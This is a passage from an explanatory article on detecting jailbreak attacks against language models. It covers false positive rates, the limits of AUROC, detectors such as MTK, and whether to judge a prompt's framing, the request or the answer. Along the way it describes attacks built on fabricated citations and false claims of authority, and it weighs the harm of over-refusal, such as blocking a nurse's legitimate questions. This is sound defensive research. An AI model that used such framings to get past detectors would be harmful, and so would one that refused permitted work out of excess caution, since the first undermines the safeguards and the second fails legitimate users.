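The true share of attacks is unknown for most services, but the calculation shows why test results can mislead. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced a detector called MTK, used equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts in every test. With that mix, 99% of the example detector's alarms would be correct.

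Giarrusso and colleagues argue that blocking a harmless prompt is less serious than missing an attack. That may be true of a single message, but here the company must weigh 95 blocked attacks against 999 blocked customers. False alarms also affect some users more than others. If errors were random and the false alarm rate were 1%, someone who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, a nurse who asks about lethal doses every week would get far more of them than someone who asks for recipes, which adds to the harm of refusing real professionals.

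A detector's false positive rate can also be much higher in use than in testing. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four activation-based or gradient-based detectors on 12 families of jailbreak, using four older open-weight models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless messages from real chatbot users. One of the detectors, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these messages, depending on the model. A simple probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8%. Real users probably write in more varied ways than the people who compose instruction datasets.

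Using real messages to set the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. AUROC, a common summary score, can hide this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Suppose every attack in some family scores higher than 97% of harmless prompts but lower than the remaining 3%. The AUROC is 0.97, which looks excellent, but a company that can tolerate only a 1% false positive rate must set the threshold above all of those attacks, so the detector catches none of them.

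Tehabsim and colleagues found real cases in which a detector had a high AUROC but low recall for a particular family. They also found that changing the example prompts some detectors use for reference could improve coverage of one family while reducing coverage of another. They recommend reporting recall separately for each family at a stated low false positive rate, measured on realistic traffic. For authority impersonation, that would mean separate results for source claims, speaker claims, role imitation and model claims, with honest citations and true credentials among the harmless prompts. None of the detectors described here has such results.

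A company can reduce the damage from false alarms by using an alarm to start a second check instead of blocking the message. Suppose a slower judge reviews the 1,094 alarms, catching 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless messages. About 86 attacks and 50 harmless messages remain flagged, so 63% of the flagged messages are attacks. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag messages because they contain the word "research", the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

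### Judging the framing, the request or the answer

Judging a prompt's framing is useful mainly because attackers can reuse one framing for many goals. A detector that recognises the framing could stop an attack before the model has written anything, even when the goal is new or well hidden. However, honest people use the same framings. GoalFrameBench includes a harmless request for advice on protecting films and books from piracy, presented as research for a movie script. A detector that perfectly separated framing from goal would give this request the same score as a harmful one in the same framing, so it would either flag both or miss both. Some mixing of the two signals may therefore help, and Farzam and colleagues avoid training for complete separation.

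Judging the request means setting the claimed authority aside and asking whether the assistant should give this content to anyone who might plausibly ask. A false citation then gains the attacker nothing, and the detector doesn't need to check whether it is real. The harm instruction outperformed the authenticity instruction in the DarkCite experiment, which supports this approach. But a detector may not recognise a well-disguised request, as when GPT-5 missed a third of the attacks without a taxonomy. This approach also ignores true claims, so a verified clinician gets the same answer as an anonymous user unless the system receives the verification some other way.

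Judging the answer has the advantage that the payload must appear there for the attack to succeed. If the assistant invents a handbook entry that says to ask at reception, no secret has leaked and there is nothing to block, whatever the visitor intended. The paper on MTK has a measure that reflects this, the chance that an attack both works and escapes the detector:

$$\mathrm{eASR} = \mathrm{ASR} \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

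If 30% of attacks work and the detector misses 10% of all attacks, multiplying the two rates gives 3% that work and go undetected. This estimate is valid only if successful attacks are no harder to detect than failed ones, which is doubtful when the same false claim of authority has to get past both the model and the detector.

An answer check requires the model to write the answer first, which adds computation and delay, and the check misses whatever its filter misses. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) warns that general moderation filters may miss subtler jailbreak strategies. In the DarkCite experiment, OpenAI's moderation filter stopped only about a quarter of the successful attacks. If the filter is an LLM judge, removing the attribution before the judge grades the content could keep a fabricated citation from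 misleading it.

A false claim of authority can be worded exactly like a true one, so the request and the answer are better grounds for refusing than the framing. Framing is more useful for deciding which conversations to examine more closely. For example, if an assistant holds the code to a storeroom, a message that mentions the fire service might lead it to ask for a login, but the rule that protects the code applies to everyone who hasn't logged in, whether or not they claim to be an inspector.
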